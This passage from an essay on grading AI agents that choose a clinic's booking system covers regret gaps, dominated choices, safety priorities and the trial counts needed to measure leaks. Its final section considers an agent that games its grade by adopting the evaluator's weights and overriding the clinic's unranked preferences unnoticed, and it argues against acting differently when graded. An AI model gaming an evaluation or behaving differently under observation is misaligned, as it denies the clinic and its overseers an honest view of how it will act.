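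Rescaling one of the functions can change the size of the gap, but never whether it is zero. If mixtures count, multiplying the waiting scores by ten raises C's gap from 0.28 to 0.56 and B-minus's from 1 to 2. An evaluator who wants to average gaps over many decisions therefore has to fix the scales beforehand, for the same reasons as with minimax regret.

Guan and Xu (2026) note in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* that a choice with a gap of zero can still be dominated. Suppose the agent buys a system that scores 10 for staff time and 3 for waiting. A ties with it on staff time and scores one point more on waiting, so A is better, but its smallest advantage is zero. The evaluator should therefore also count how often the agent makes a dominated choice, whatever the size of the gap.

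If the managers narrow their range of exchange rates, the score becomes stricter. With the earlier range of 1 to 1.5 points of staff time per point of waiting, A beats C by at least 0.15 points, so C has a gap of 0.15 even without mixtures.

The evaluator should score related choices together. In the earlier example with two purchases, an agent that takes the 6-point gain both times has a gap of zero on each purchase. Its gap for the pair is 4, because it could have gained 10 points on each scale. Similarly, an agent that swaps B for A and then A for B-minus has a gap of zero at each swap but a gap of 1 for the series.

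### What the gap leaves out

The gap is a lenient measure. An agent that always bought the system with the highest staff-time score would have a gap of zero on every menu, however long patients had to wait. Guan and Xu use this fact to design a learning program that looks for a scale on which one option is clearly best and picks that option from then on. The program keeps its total gap low but learns little about the other scales. In their tests on real data, this sometimes made its choices less fair across the scales.

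The clinic's doctors would have good reason to object to such an agent. As in a litmus test, the evaluator can report how often the agent favoured staff time when the clinic had no ranking. That figure has no right value, but the managers may want the agent to favour staff time more or less often.

The gap is lenient, but it should still catch some failures. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Davidson and colleagues in which language models negotiated over several issues and often accepted dominated offers.

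### Absolute priorities and the limits of testing

If the principal gives one attribute absolute priority, the evaluator should report that attribute separately. Suppose D is available again. For an agent that selects A, the first figure is the 0.0001 increase in the yearly probability of a leak, compared with the safest system on the menu. The second figure is the gap in staff time and waiting, which the evaluator calculates only among systems that are as safe as the agent's choice. The evaluator compares agents on the second figure only if they tie on the first.

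Combining the two figures can give the wrong agent the higher score. With equal weights and the earlier penalty of 50,000 per leak, an agent that selects D, which the clinic prefers, scores 6 points lower than one that selects A.

The evaluator also can't easily measure the first figure by watching what happens. Suppose we want to confirm that D leaks less often than A, accepting a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and requiring an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one. The number of trials we need for each system is roughly

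n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With leak probabilities of 0.0020 and 0.0019, n is about 3 million. Since these are yearly probabilities, each trial is one clinic using the system for a year. If D's leak probability were 0.0010, about 23,500 trials would be enough, but that is still far more than any clinic could run.

An evaluator should therefore score the agent on its decisions, not on the number of leaks. They can state the leak probabilities in the task and check whether the agent chooses D. This shows whether the agent respects the priority when it is given the probabilities. The evaluator has to judge the agent's own estimates separately, from security audits and the agent's reasoning.

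### When the agent knows how it will be graded

Suppose the agent knows that an evaluator will grade it with equal weights, and that the clinic can't rank A and B. It could maximise the grade and select A. It will then never select a dominated system from among equally safe ones, its choices will be consistent from one purchase to the next, and the evaluator can compare it with other agents.

The objection is that the evaluator's weights then determine the answer to a question the clinic should decide. The agent would replace B with A without asking, and because it scored well, nobody would have a reason to investigate. The argument for maximising fails if the function contradicts a preference the clinic does have. For example, with the penalty of 50,000, the agent would choose A over D.

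Alternatively, the agent could follow inertia and act only on unanimous comparisons. It could then justify each change to both the receptionists and the doctors. But it would keep B indefinitely, lose a point each time, and get the same grade as an agent that had misjudged the two systems. If developers kept only the agents with the best grades, they would discard this one.

Third, the agent could disclose the weights and refer the remaining choices to the managers. It would reject B-minus without asking them, report that A wins by a point with equal weights and that B wins if waiting counts for 1.5 times as much, and ask them to choose. The clinic still decides what it values, and the evaluator can see where the weights affected the result.

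But asking takes up the managers' time, and they may approve whatever the agent lists first. Many tests give no credit for asking, and in some the agent has nobody to ask. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain for a user, compares benchmarks on features that include whether they have a channel for asking or obtaining consent. An evaluator could leave referred decisions out of the grade, much as Nielsen and Rigotti left unranked pairs out of their estimates, and apply a small penalty for each referral so that the agent doesn't refer everything.

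Disclosing and referring seems the best policy for a purchase as important as a booking system. For small purchases that are easy to reverse, the agent can reasonably use the evaluator's weights if the managers have agreed to them. It should follow the same policy whether or not anyone is grading it, because otherwise the clinic can't use the grade to predict how the agent will behave once it is in use. If A would score higher but the clinic prefers D, the agent should select D, accept the lower score and tell the evaluator why.
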